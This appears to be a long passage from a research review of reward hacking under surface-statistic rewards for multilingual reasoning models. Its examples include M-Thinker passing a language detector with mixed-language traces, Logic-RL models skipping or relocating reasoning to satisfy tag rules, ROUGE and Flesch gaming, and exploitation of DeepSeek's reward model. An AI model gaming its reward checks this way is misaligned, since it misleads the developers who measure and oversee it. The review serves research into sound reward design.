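| Responses sampled (*n*, approximate) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from experiments with *n* up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to 60,000.

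One of their examples shows over-optimisation on a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the gold score was back up to 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

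Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall after the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. Simple random noise in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would not make the gold score fall.

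### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their theory, responses have normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ, and a proxy learns from *M* comparisons. If the KL divergence is at most *K*, the average gain in gold score is at most

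$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given question. While *K* is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. Once the data term is smaller, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may lower the actual score. The safe KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If *p* were 0.01, the data term would be about 2.6 for 600 comparisons and 8.7 for 300,000.

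Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying *M* from 600 to 300,000. They optimised using best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on log *M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The √(log *M*) curve was therefore not clearly better than the log *M* curve. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method, the √(log *M*) curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation. They leave tests with actual training and human preferences to future work.

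### How far this applies to the share

The law about preference data has no direct equivalent for a word counter, because the counter doesn't learn from preferences. The counter's errors come from its definition, so more data won't reduce them. A rule that counts Thai letters also works the same way on unusual text as on ordinary text, while a learned reward model can give a high score to nonsense unlike anything in its training data. Shares that depend on a language classifier are a partial exception, because a classifier can also mislabel unusual text with high confidence.

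The share can't rise above 100%, which limits the possible damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimisation is harmful if the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts often enough, and otherwise may be merely useless. If readability is also scored from 0 to 1, it can never differ from the share by more than 1. This rules out the unlimited losses that Gao and colleagues' curves imply at large distances, but readability could still fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

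A bounded and perfectly computed share can still produce a rise followed by a fall. Suppose that a model's traces are of three kinds, with these invented figures:

| Kind of trace | Proportion | Share | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long English passages | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| A few familiar foreign terms | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| No foreign words | 10% | 100% | 70% |

The traces without foreign words are less readable than those with a few because some contain awkward substitutes for technical terms. If a developer samples *n* traces for each question and keeps the one with the highest share, the averages are:

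| *n* | Average share | Readable traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 73% |
| 3 | 95.4% | 83% |
| 16 | 99.1% | 74% |
| 64 | 99.99% | 70% |

Choosing among three traces mostly avoids the English passages. Choosing among 64 nearly always picks a trace with no foreign words, even when a more readable one is available. Readability then levels off at 70%, because selection can't make these traces any less readable. Training can make them less readable because it changes the text itself, as happened to the all-Ukrainian traces in the earlier example of the surrogate paradox.

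Developers who use learned rewards can reduce over-optimisation by collecting new judgements on the model's latest responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that *k* rounds of this would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. To get a similar benefit with the share of target-language tokens, a developer would have to change the formula, for instance by exempting technical terms, because recomputing the share on new traces applies the same formula again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory supports such revisions, since they show that a person who keeps updating the proxy can gain value where a fixed proxy would eventually destroy it.

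### What penalties, small weights and early stopping can do

The penalty that many versions of GRPO use to keep a model near its reference copy is a KL penalty, which subtracts *c* times the KL divergence from the reward. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for response *y*, the ideal solution, which Aouad and colleagues imitate in their reweighting test, is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/c}$$

If the reward depends only on the share, ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of two traces with the same share by the same factor. A clear Ukrainian trace and a muddled one, both at 100%, would keep their original relative odds. This training would therefore avoid the surrogate paradox in the earlier example, as selection does. Real training only approximates this ideal, because each update changes weights that affect many texts at once.

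The penalty may also be too weak to restrain the model. Suppose a trace entirely in Ukrainian gets 0.1 more reward than one entirely in English. With *c* = 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of the Ukrainian trace by *e*, or about 2.7. With *c* = 0.001, it multiplies them by *e*¹⁰⁰, so the penalty has practically no effect. (GRPO rescales rewards, so the effective figures would differ.) *DeepSeek-R1* used a coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so the penalty limited how quickly the model changed but set no fixed limit on how far it could move from the original.

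A stronger KL penalty can block the change that the developer wants, because KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether the change was good. If a model reasons in Thai once in a hundred times, making it always do so requires a divergence of about 4.6 nats, even if its Thai is excellent. Making it leave out one important reasoning step might require far less. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, the penalty did slow the change of language.

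In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A small weight reduces the share's influence when it competes with accuracy, but doesn't change which traces the share favours. In the ideal solution above, halving the weight has the same effect on the share's influence as doubling *c*. In GRPO, the weight cancels out when every answer in a group is correct, as the advantage calculation showed.

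Early stopping can keep most of the benefit if the developer knows when to stop. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. The 95% cap on the threshold in progressive code-switching has a similar effect on the language bonus. But a developer can't tell from the proxy alone when performance on the true objective has peaked. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed. In the best-of-*n* example, a developer who watched only the share would choose 64 samples over three, and would need people to read the traces to find the mistake.

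## How do models game surface statistics?

A model games a reward, or "reward hacks", when it raises its score in a way that does not serve the objective. The clearest case for a language reward involves M-Thinker, Zhang and colleagues' method, which gives −1 to any response in which a detector finds a language other than the question's. When other researchers reproduced the method, their model solved competition problems about as well as any they trained, but it could produce Thai that a Thai speaker would struggle to read.

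### Mixed text that counts as Thai

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* reports the reproduction, run as a comparison for its own method, PCS. One test problem, written in Thai, is to find the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 is a terminating decimal. The fraction 1/*n* terminates only if *n* has no prime factors except 2 and 5, so an odd *n* must be a power of 5. Only 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 are in range. There are 1,005 odd numbers below 2010, so the probability is 5/1005, or 1/201. The required answer is the numerator plus the denominator, which is 202.

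The M-Thinker model reaches 202 by this argument. It restates the problem in ordinary Thai, then mixes languages. The line that gives the condition on *n* uses the Thai word for "condition", the Chinese word for "must" and the English phrase "factors into". Korean words for "first term" and "total" appear later. As mentioned earlier, langdetect labelled this trace as Thai with near certainty. It listed no other language, so M-Thinker's rule would not penalise the response, since it does so only when another language is listed.

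Langdetect's design makes this error likely. The program compares a text's letter sequences with a stored profile for each language. Thai letters are common in only one profile, so a moderate amount of Thai makes every other language look very improbable. The code also discards Latin letters before guessing if other letters outnumber them by more than two to one, so English phrases in a mostly Thai text have no effect on the result.

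### Why the judge mattered

A correct response that passes M-Thinker's language check earns 1 plus an alignment score, a judge model's rating from 0 to 1 of how well the response matches an English solution. The PCS researchers also trained models with a similar whole-response check but no judge, giving a bonus of 0.1 to responses in the right language. They found the check largely effective in those runs.

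Their results on MMATH, a set of competition problems, show the difference. Dividing the percentage of responses that were both correct and consistent by the percentage that were correct gives the proportion of correct answers in which at least 90% of the steps were in the question's language:

| Language | Bonus only, 4B model | M-Thinker, 4B | Bonus only, 8B | M-Thinker, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
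| French | 50% | 28% | 88% | 80% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 65% | 94% | 88% |
| Japanese | 86% | 82% | 100% | 96% |
| Korean | 70% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Thai | 96% | 74% | 99% | 90% |

M-Thinker's correct answers were less consistent in nine of the ten comparisons. "Largely effective" overstates how well the bonus worked on the smaller model, since half of that model's correct French answers failed the step-by-step test.

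The PCS researchers think that M-Thinker's model used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to get a better alignment score, while including enough Thai to pass the detector. The GRPO formula shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose four rollouts for a Thai question are all correct and all pass the check, with alignment scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Under the simple bonus, they receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero. With the judge's scores included, they receive 1.6 to 1.9, and their advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34. If the higher-scoring rollouts contain more English, training makes English more likely, and the language penalty doesn't apply until the detector finds a language other than Thai.

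The judge's score alone does not keep responses in the target language. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language penalty and kept the judge, none of the responses for the five training languages passed the language check.

The size of M-Thinker's penalty might also explain the reproduction's results. The penalty is far larger than a bonus of 0.1, and it could push a model to satisfy the detector in any way it can, with or without a judge. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the large penalty and no judge, and its responses passed the check 99.16% of the time, compared with 99.19% with the judge. But they measured this with the same kind of check they used in training, so the result can't show whether removing the judge also removed the hidden mixing.

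### Measuring M-Thinker more strictly

The threshold test suggests how much mixing the whole-response check missed. Raising the required share of steps from 80% to 95% cut M-Thinker's score for correct and consistent responses from 38.2% to 22.9%, so in about 15% of all responses the answer was right and the share was between those two thresholds. The same calculation gives 3.6% for PCS and 4.4% for the simple bonus. Most of M-Thinker's drop came between 90% and 95%, since it still scored 34.0% at a threshold of 90%.

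This test favours PCS, because PCS trained its model on the same step-level share. The test probably also understates M-Thinker's mixing, because langdetect labels each line separately here and can label a line "Thai" even if it also contains Chinese and English words.

*AdaMame* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026), a paper from a different group, found a much larger problem when it compared its own training method with the 1.5-billion-parameter M-Thinker models. Its language score combines a check on each line with a check for English words inside lines. The table compares its results on grade-school problems with Zhang and colleagues' results on MMATH, averaged over the same five training languages. Accuracy is the percentage of problems a model solved in at least one of four attempts.

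| Model | Passed Zhang and colleagues' check | Ki and colleagues' language score | Ki and colleagues' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0% | 51.9% | 46.9% |
| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2% | 0.3% | 62.0% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 99.5% | 0.1% | 69.5% |

M-Thinker nearly solved the language problem by one measure but eliminated the model's existing language consistency by the other. The two groups used different problems, but Ki and colleagues attribute the low scores to heavy language mixing within traces, which a single label for the whole text doesn't capture.

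A score of 0.1% does not mean that the traces contain almost no French or Thai. The score is the harmonic mean of the line-level and word-level results, and a harmonic mean is close to zero whenever either part is. If the line-level result were 99% and the word-level result 0.05%, the score would be

$$\frac{2 \times 99 \times 0.05}{99 + 0.05} \approx 0.1\%$$

Finer measures also tend to give lower figures even without gaming. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found consistently lower compliance when measured by token than by sentence, probably because the language of a single token is hard to identify and sentences contain borrowed or quoted words. This can't explain the fall from 51.9% to 0.1%, because Ki and colleagues scored the original model the same way.

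Their own method gives some further evidence that the judge was the problem. It uses no judge, and multiplies the reward for a correct answer if a detector assigns the whole response to the question's language. In the five training languages, the resulting model scored 80.6% on the strict measure, against 80.1% for a model they trained from the same starting point without a language reward. The language reward helped little there, but it didn't cause a collapse.

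### Other routes to a high share

Rewarding the share of target-language tokens could in principle lead a model to write very short traces, because a trace of one Ukrainian word has a share of 100%. A reward for correct answers discourages this on problems that need several steps. Ki and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model averages about 160 tokens per response, compared with about 1,700 for the original. Most of the shortening happened before the language reward was introduced, when the model learned to imitate solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, and their model without that reward was equally brief. Accuracy across all the languages they tested rose from 50.8% to 67.9%, so the missing text wasn't essential.

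A model could raise the share by padding its trace with filler in the target language. If a trace has 50 English words and 50 Ukrainian ones, another 400 words of Ukrainian filler raise the share from 50% to 90%. The nearest thing to an observed case came from imitation, not from a language reward. A 4-billion-parameter model in the PCS experiments began to repeat itself badly in Japanese after fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam benchmark, 96.1% of its steps were in Japanese, but only 0.6% of its answers were correct. The share doesn't reveal this kind of failure, so PCS relies on a separate rule against repetition, which applies, for instance, if a line of more than 50 characters occurs ten times.

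English inside mathematics can also go uncounted, because most counting programs delete mathematics first. The M-Thinker trace about odd numbers writes its final probability as a fraction with "number of favorable" above "total number", in English, inside the formula. The PCS model's answer to the same problem has Thai words there. One trace doesn't show that the reward caused this, since the model may have copied the layout of English solutions. A developer could find out by counting the English words inside formulas before and after training. The PCS researchers made a similar check for English packed into long lines and found very little.

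A model can also move its reasoning outside the text that the program scores. Some designs don't score the reasoning in the first place. CURE-Med, a method for medical questions in 13 languages, gives language consistency a weight of 0.30 in its reward, but Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show Your Work in Swahili* that it checks only the final answer. A model could reason entirely in English without losing any of the reward for language consistency.

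Lundin and colleagues score the reasoning itself, which their model, Fikiria, writes in Swahili between a pair of tags. They switched off the base model's built-in thinking mode, which first produces a separate block of reasoning, partly because that block probably brought in English. With the mode on, a model might have solved each problem in English in the first block and then written a Swahili version for the scored section.

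Models have moved their reasoning in this way when rewarded for format. In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles and rewarded it for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. They had to tighten the rules repeatedly because the model skipped the reasoning section, put its reasoning inside the answer tags, or filled the section with a stock phrase such as "thinking process here". This route is still hypothetical for language rewards.

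A model can also earn the reward by learning a different rule from the intended one. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) rewarded models for reasoning in the language of the prompt. When prompts were in languages the models had trained on, 94.9% of rollouts used the prompt's language. But when models trained on a single language got prompts in an unfamiliar one, only 35.0% of their rollouts used the prompt's language, while 51.0% used the training language. If every training prompt is in Korean, a model gets the same reward for learning "reason in Korean" as for learning "reason in the user's language". Models trained on several languages consistently matched the prompt, even in languages that were new to them. A developer who looked only at the 94.9% would be misled about the single-language models, even though those models didn't exploit a flaw in the detector.

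### Rewarding overlap with a reference

Developers were using surface statistics as rewards well before reasoning models, mainly for translation and summarisation. The best-known statistic is BLEU, which compares a translation with one by a human. For each length *n* from one to four words, let *p*ₙ be the fraction of the translation's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference. If the translation has *c* words and the reference has *r*, then

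$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor in BLEU penalises short translations. If a system outputs only the first ten words of a 20-word reference, every sequence matches, but the score is *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37. BLEU includes this factor to stop systems from scoring well by saying very little, which the target-language share does nothing to prevent.

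In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu and colleagues refined a translation system by rewarding it for high scores on a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences. For English to French, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the average rating from human judges went from 4.46 to 4.44 out of 6. The reward raised BLEU without improving the translations enough for people to notice. It did no clear harm either, perhaps because they also kept training the system to imitate human translations.

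Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) got a more worrying result in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They used ROUGE-L to train a system to summarise news articles. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that a summary and its reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Human judges then rated the summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
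|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reference summaries | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The system with the highest ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries, and its sentences often broke off near the end. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so a fragment can score well if it contains the right words in the right order. Combining the reward with imitation lowered the ROUGE score by about two points but produced the summaries people liked best. Imitation rewards the model for predicting each word a human writer used, including the small words that hold a sentence together.

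### When similar meaning is enough

A reward that ignores wording can have the opposite weakness. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* describes a model trained for Tibetan–Chinese translation with a score for similarity of meaning. The score comes from an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that mean similar things. Such a score can be high for mixed text, so the researchers combined it with the script check described earlier. These are the average similarity scores for different combinations of rewards:

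| Reward | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.56 |
| Similarity and script check | 0.72 |
| BLEU and script check | 0.64 |
| BLEU, similarity and script check | 0.62 |
| BLEU and similarity, no script check | 0.23 |

Without the script check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, but the last row doesn't quite fit. If mixing had exploited the embedding model, the similarity score should have risen, but it fell far below the starting point. They also don't report a run with the similarity reward alone, which would test this directly. The experiment shows that this set-up needed the script check, but not that mixing the languages increased the reward.

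The comparison between training on BLEU and training on similarity isn't neutral either. The final measure is similarity, so a model trained on BLEU would naturally do worse.

### Length, readability formulas and tags

Response length is a crude statistic, but it explains much of what happens when developers train chatbots on human preferences. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the usual learned reward with one based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model, as measured by another language model's preferences. But such judges are biased towards long answers. Dubois and colleagues (2024), who developed a length correction for the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared a version of GPT-4 with its own standard answers. Its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3% when it was prompted to be more verbose, and fell to 22.9% when it was prompted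 to be concise. A length reward can therefore look successful because the evaluation is also biased towards long answers.

With reasoning models, developers more often want shorter text, to save computing costs. A plain reward for brevity would invite a quick guess. The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoided this in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) by treating correct and wrong answers differently. For each response, the program calculates

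$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest in group}}{\text{longest in group} - \text{shortest in group}}$$

A correct response gets λ as its length reward, while a wrong one gets λ only if λ is negative and 0 otherwise, so the shortest correct response gains 0.5 but a short wrong one gains nothing. Moonshot introduced the length reward gradually because it could slow early training. In the Tibetan experiments, however, an additional reward for keeping to a length constraint did not improve the translations, and it lowered the model's score on a Chinese reading test by about two points.

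Readability formulas seem closer to what a user wants than either length or language. The most familiar is the Flesch reading ease score for English, where higher means easier:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A 20-word sentence with 28 syllables scores 68.1 on the Flesch Reading Ease formula. Putting a full stop after every fifth word raises the score to 83.3, even if the breaks fall in the middle of phrases. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) made simple changes of this kind to the output of text-simplification systems. The changes dramatically improved the related Flesch-Kincaid score, with little effect on other automatic measures. The study edited finished text and didn't train a model, but a reward based on the formula would favour the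 same edits. A developer would also need a separate formula for each language, since the constants depend on typical English words and sentences.

Rewards for format tags have worked better. The main purpose of the tags is to let a program separate the working from the answer, and a program can check that almost completely. *Logic-RL* shows that a model can still meet a badly written tag rule without reasoning. DeepSeek gave its tag reward the same weight as accuracy when it trained R1-Zero, but once every rollout in a group has the tags, their format rewards are equal and training depends on other differences between them.

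A test score can mislead when it is read as a measure of ability but also depends on answer format. In Lundin and colleagues' test of Swahili mathematics, GPT-4o scored 68.0% and Fikiria 79.2%. GPT-4o lost some of its marks because a strict checker rejected answers with extra characters, such as a dollar sign before 18. In an earlier study that chose the best prompt for each model, GPT-4o scored 78.8%. Much of the apparent difference in mathematical ability may therefore come from how the models formatted their answers.

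### DeepSeek's learned reward

A learned reward model can account for qualities that no counting program measures, such as an answer's relevance. DeepSeek used one to score how helpful R1's answers were to general questions. To build it, the team collected pairs of responses and used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times, randomly varying the order of the two responses. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure that preferred and rejected responses were of comparable length across the data. This left 66,000 pairs.

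These precautions against known biases weren't enough. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a training run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The team explains that a model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, producing responses that score well but aren't what people prefer. The team therefore restricted preference-based rewards to the last 400 steps.

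The figure shows that the reward was an unreliable guide to programming ability, but it doesn't prove that the language model exploited the reward. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user sees, not the reasoning before it, and it learned from questions that didn't require reasoning. The answers could have become truly more helpful while the language model got worse at programming. People would have to compare early and late responses to tell the two explanations apart.

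Model-based rewards also depend heavily on which model does the judging. When Zhang and colleagues replaced M-Thinker's judge with a much smaller one, the share of responses that were both correct and consistent by their check fell from 36.9% to 32.9%, which was lower than the 34.4% they measured with no judge.

### Why some crude rewards held up

BLEU has gained a poor reputation since its early use in translation. *BLEUBERI* (2025) cites weak correlations with human judgement in translation, summarisation, programming and question answering. It nevertheless used BLEU as the reward for training language models to follow general instructions. The researchers selected difficult instructions, obtained good reference answers from strong models, and trained with GRPO. These models performed about as well as models trained with a learned reward, and human evaluators found their answers comparable.

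The two findings are compatible because a measure can score text too low or too high. BLEU often gives a low score to a good answer that uses different words from the reference. This is a serious fault when comparing translation systems, but in training it mostly means that some good rollouts go unrewarded. A high score for bad text is more dangerous in training, because once a model produces such text, GRPO makes the model more likely to produce it again. BLEU is less prone to this error, because it is hard to write nonsense that matches many four-word sequences from a good answer to the same question.

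Nearly all good Ukrainian text has a high target-language share, but so do repetition, empty filler and wrong arguments. A reward based on this share therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training to keep the model from producing bad text. A whole-response check worked fairly well on the PCS researchers' larger model when the only other reward was for accuracy. A very similar check let through large amounts of mixed-language text when a judge gave extra reward for English-style reasoning.

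Overlap with a reference still isn't safe in general, as the ROUGE summaries show. BLEU may have an advantage over ROUGE-L because it matches longer word sequences, while ROUGE-L accepts gaps. The models in *BLEUBERI* also wrote fluently before training, whereas the 2017 summariser had learned to write only from its news articles. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered more.

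Fikiria applies the idea of a reference to reasoning in the user's language. Lundin and colleagues translated a large set of English problems and their solutions into Swahili by machine, then kept about 2,300 of the better translations for training. If a response has the right tags, an equation in its working and a minimum length, it earns

$$R = 0.25 \times \text{ChrF++} + 0.50 \times \text{accuracy}$$

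ChrF++ measures how many short sequences of letters and words the model's working shares with the Swahili solution. English working shares few of them, so the reward favours Swahili without counting Swahili words. The reward is also weighted so that a correct answer with no overlap earns more than a wrong one with perfect overlap. Lundin and colleagues considered a learned measure of translation quality but rejected it, partly because they worried about reward hacking.

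In early experiments, a language classifier's confidence that the working was in Swahili rose steadily during training. Two Swahili-speaking members of the research team then compared Fikiria's solutions with GPT-4o's, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o's overall, but when they chose Fikiria's, the most common reason was better Swahili (12 of 22 cases). This is roughly what one would expect from a reward for Swahili wording, but the researchers didn't train a version without the ChrF++ term, so the good Swahili may have come from earlier training on African languages.

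Like the target-language share, ChrF++ is largely insensitive to sentence order. It compares sequences of at most six characters or two words, so rearranging the sentences of a solution changes only the few sequences that cross a sentence boundary. A solution with its sentences in the wrong order would keep almost its whole score, although students would struggle to follow it.

A reference also helps less when good answers can differ widely. In the Tibetan study, supervised fine-tuning produced more overlap with the references than the similarity reward did, for both translations and headlines. A language model acting as judge preferred the fine-tuned model's translations in 59.2% of comparisons and the other model's in 33.5%. For headlines, where many wordings can suit the same article, the judge preferred the model trained with the similarity reward, by 51.2% to 35.1%. A short arithmetic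 solution is probably more like a translation, since there are few sensible ways to set out the steps. A competition problem with several possible proofs is more like a headline, and a reward for overlap could push the model away from a clear argument that the reference doesn't use.

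## What can downstream accuracy show about the proxy?

Studies of language rewards nearly always report downstream accuracy, the share of correct answers on test problems outside the training reward. Accuracy is easy to measure, and a developer needs to know how much a language reward lowers it. The published reductions range from zero to about eight percentage points, but some of these figures come from comparisons that can't isolate the reward's effect.

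### What the early rewards cost

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a direct test on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on R1's training data. The team trained the model further with reinforcement learning, with and without the language consistency reward. Language consistency gradually got worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The team accepted the lower coding scores because they considered the output more readable, though the test measured only consistency and benchmark scores.

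We can't tell from R1's accuracy whether the reward lowered it. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%, but the team also trained R1 to imitate example solutions and put it through further rounds of training, and either could have hidden a loss caused by the reward.

The accuracy lost by rewarding the target language is easier to see when a model would otherwise abandon that language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* repeats the run in which Llama switched from Ukrainian to English, this time with a reward for Ukrainian words. The model kept reasoning mostly in Ukrainian, but its accuracy rose noticeably less than the 17 points it gained in the original run.

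In the same study, rewarding Qwen for Korean words barely lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions in Korean, which was 31.0% with the reward and 31.5% without it. But the reward also had little effect on the share of Korean words, which was 75.2% with it and 71.6% without it. Guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

*Magistral* reports that Mistral's language bonus kept the model in the user's language while maintaining its performance on reasoning tasks. The paper's ablations compare batch sizes, ways of normalising advantages, and training on mathematics or code alone, but not training with and without the bonus. The closest evidence is the model's accuracy on translations of AIME 2024, where it reasoned in the language of the question:

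| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6% |
| Spanish | 69.3% |
| French | 68.5% |
| German | 66.8% |
| Italian | 66.7% |
| Russian | 65.0% |
| Chinese | 63.7% |

Mistral suggests that constraining the reasoning language might explain the lower scores in languages other than English. But the model had a similar gap between English and the other languages before this training, so the bonus may not have caused it. Testing the bonus's effect would require comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it on the same translated problems.

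### Three language rewards on the same problems

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* allows a better comparison, because its researchers trained models with several rewards and tested them on the same problems. These are average accuracies over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, whatever language the model reasoned in:

| Reward | MMATH, 4B model | MMATH, 8B | MMLU-ProX mathematics, 4B | MMLU-ProX mathematics, 8B |
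|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 32.9% | 40.0% | 75.8% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy and whole-response language bonus | 26.8% | 31.8% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| M-Thinker | 35.2% | 38.8% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| PCS | 33.0% | 38.3% | 73.9% | 79.0% |

The first two rows give the clearest estimate of how much a language reward lowers accuracy. At each size, both models started from the same fine-tuned model, and the only difference was that the second was trained with a language bonus. Accuracy was 4 to 8 percentage points lower with the bonus. It was lower in all 20 combinations of language, test and model size, but these results are not fully independent because they come from only two pairs of trained models.

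On MMATH, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 4.4 points in Portuguese and 6.6 in French, but 9.4 to 10.7 in Japanese, Korean and Thai. One would expect this if the model could carry its English reasoning over more easily to French and Portuguese.

The results on English questions complicate this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.1% on English MMATH after accuracy-only training and 39.8% after training with the bonus. The need to reason in Thai or Korean can't explain a loss on English questions, where the model could use English. The accuracy-only model may have done better because it solved its translated training problems mostly in English and so got more practice at English reasoning. If so, part of the drop in accuracy with the bonus comes from what the model didn't learn during training, not from the language it uses in the test.

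PCS lost much less accuracy than the whole-response bonus did, and at 4 billion parameters it lost none on MMATH. But PCS started from different data. All the models first learned from about 500,000 English solutions. The models in the other rows then learned from 50,000 complete solutions in the target languages, written by a stronger model, while PCS used its partly translated English solutions instead. Comparing PCS with accuracy-only training therefore mixes the effects of the reward and the starting data. The starting data probably isn't the whole explanation, since PCS-Dense was only slightly more accurate than the model with the whole-response bonus. Accuracy-only training from the PCS starting point would show how much PCS's language reward lowers accuracy.

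On the 4-billion-parameter model, M-Thinker scored 2.3 points higher on MMATH than accuracy-only training, so its reward seems to harm accuracy the least. But hidden language mixing let the model avoid some of the accuracy loss, and the judge's feedback may have improved its reasoning.

A few test problems can also shift the MMATH average noticeably. The average gives equal weight to four sets, two of which are single years of AIME with 30 problems each. If a model goes from never solving one AIME problem in a given language to always solving it, its average in that language rises by 0.8 points.

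### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

A language reward could lower accuracy because the model reasons badly in the target language, or because mixing languages is useful in itself. Better training in Thai, for example, might fix the first problem but not the second, because a model restricted to Thai would still lose the benefit of mixing.

Li and colleagues tested this on Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages at least once in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems. The researchers forced the model to continue in Chinese by removing all English text tokens from its options at each step. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. A drop this large would be unlikely if the ban had no effect (*p* = 0.0017).

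The same ban improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. The model did better when the questions were in Chinese than in English, probably because its training data contained many such problems in Chinese. Switching to English therefore meant using its weaker language for these problems.

A ban on mixing languages can help or hurt accuracy, depending on which language remains. This fits Wang and colleagues' result that forcing a model into Latin script raised its accuracy on Hindi logic puzzles. *Logic-RL* found that mixing harmed reasoning. Li and colleagues dismiss that finding because it came from a single set of logic puzzles, but their own evidence that mixing helps comes from one model on one set of mathematics problems.

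Banning English words during generation also differs from rewarding Chinese during training. QwQ had never been trained to solve these problems without English words. Where it would have written "undefined", the ban forced a less likely phrase, and every later step had to build on that phrase. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the hard constraint may itself reduce accuracy. A model trained with a language reward has thousands of attempts to learn Chinese wording that works, so the ban may overstate how much a reward would reduce accuracy.

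Li and colleagues tested whether particular switches help by generating complete answers with and without a switch at a single position. They called a switch beneficial if only the answer with the switch was correct, harmful if only the answer without it was, and neutral otherwise. They trained a small neural network to predict these labels from the model's internal activity, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao problems.

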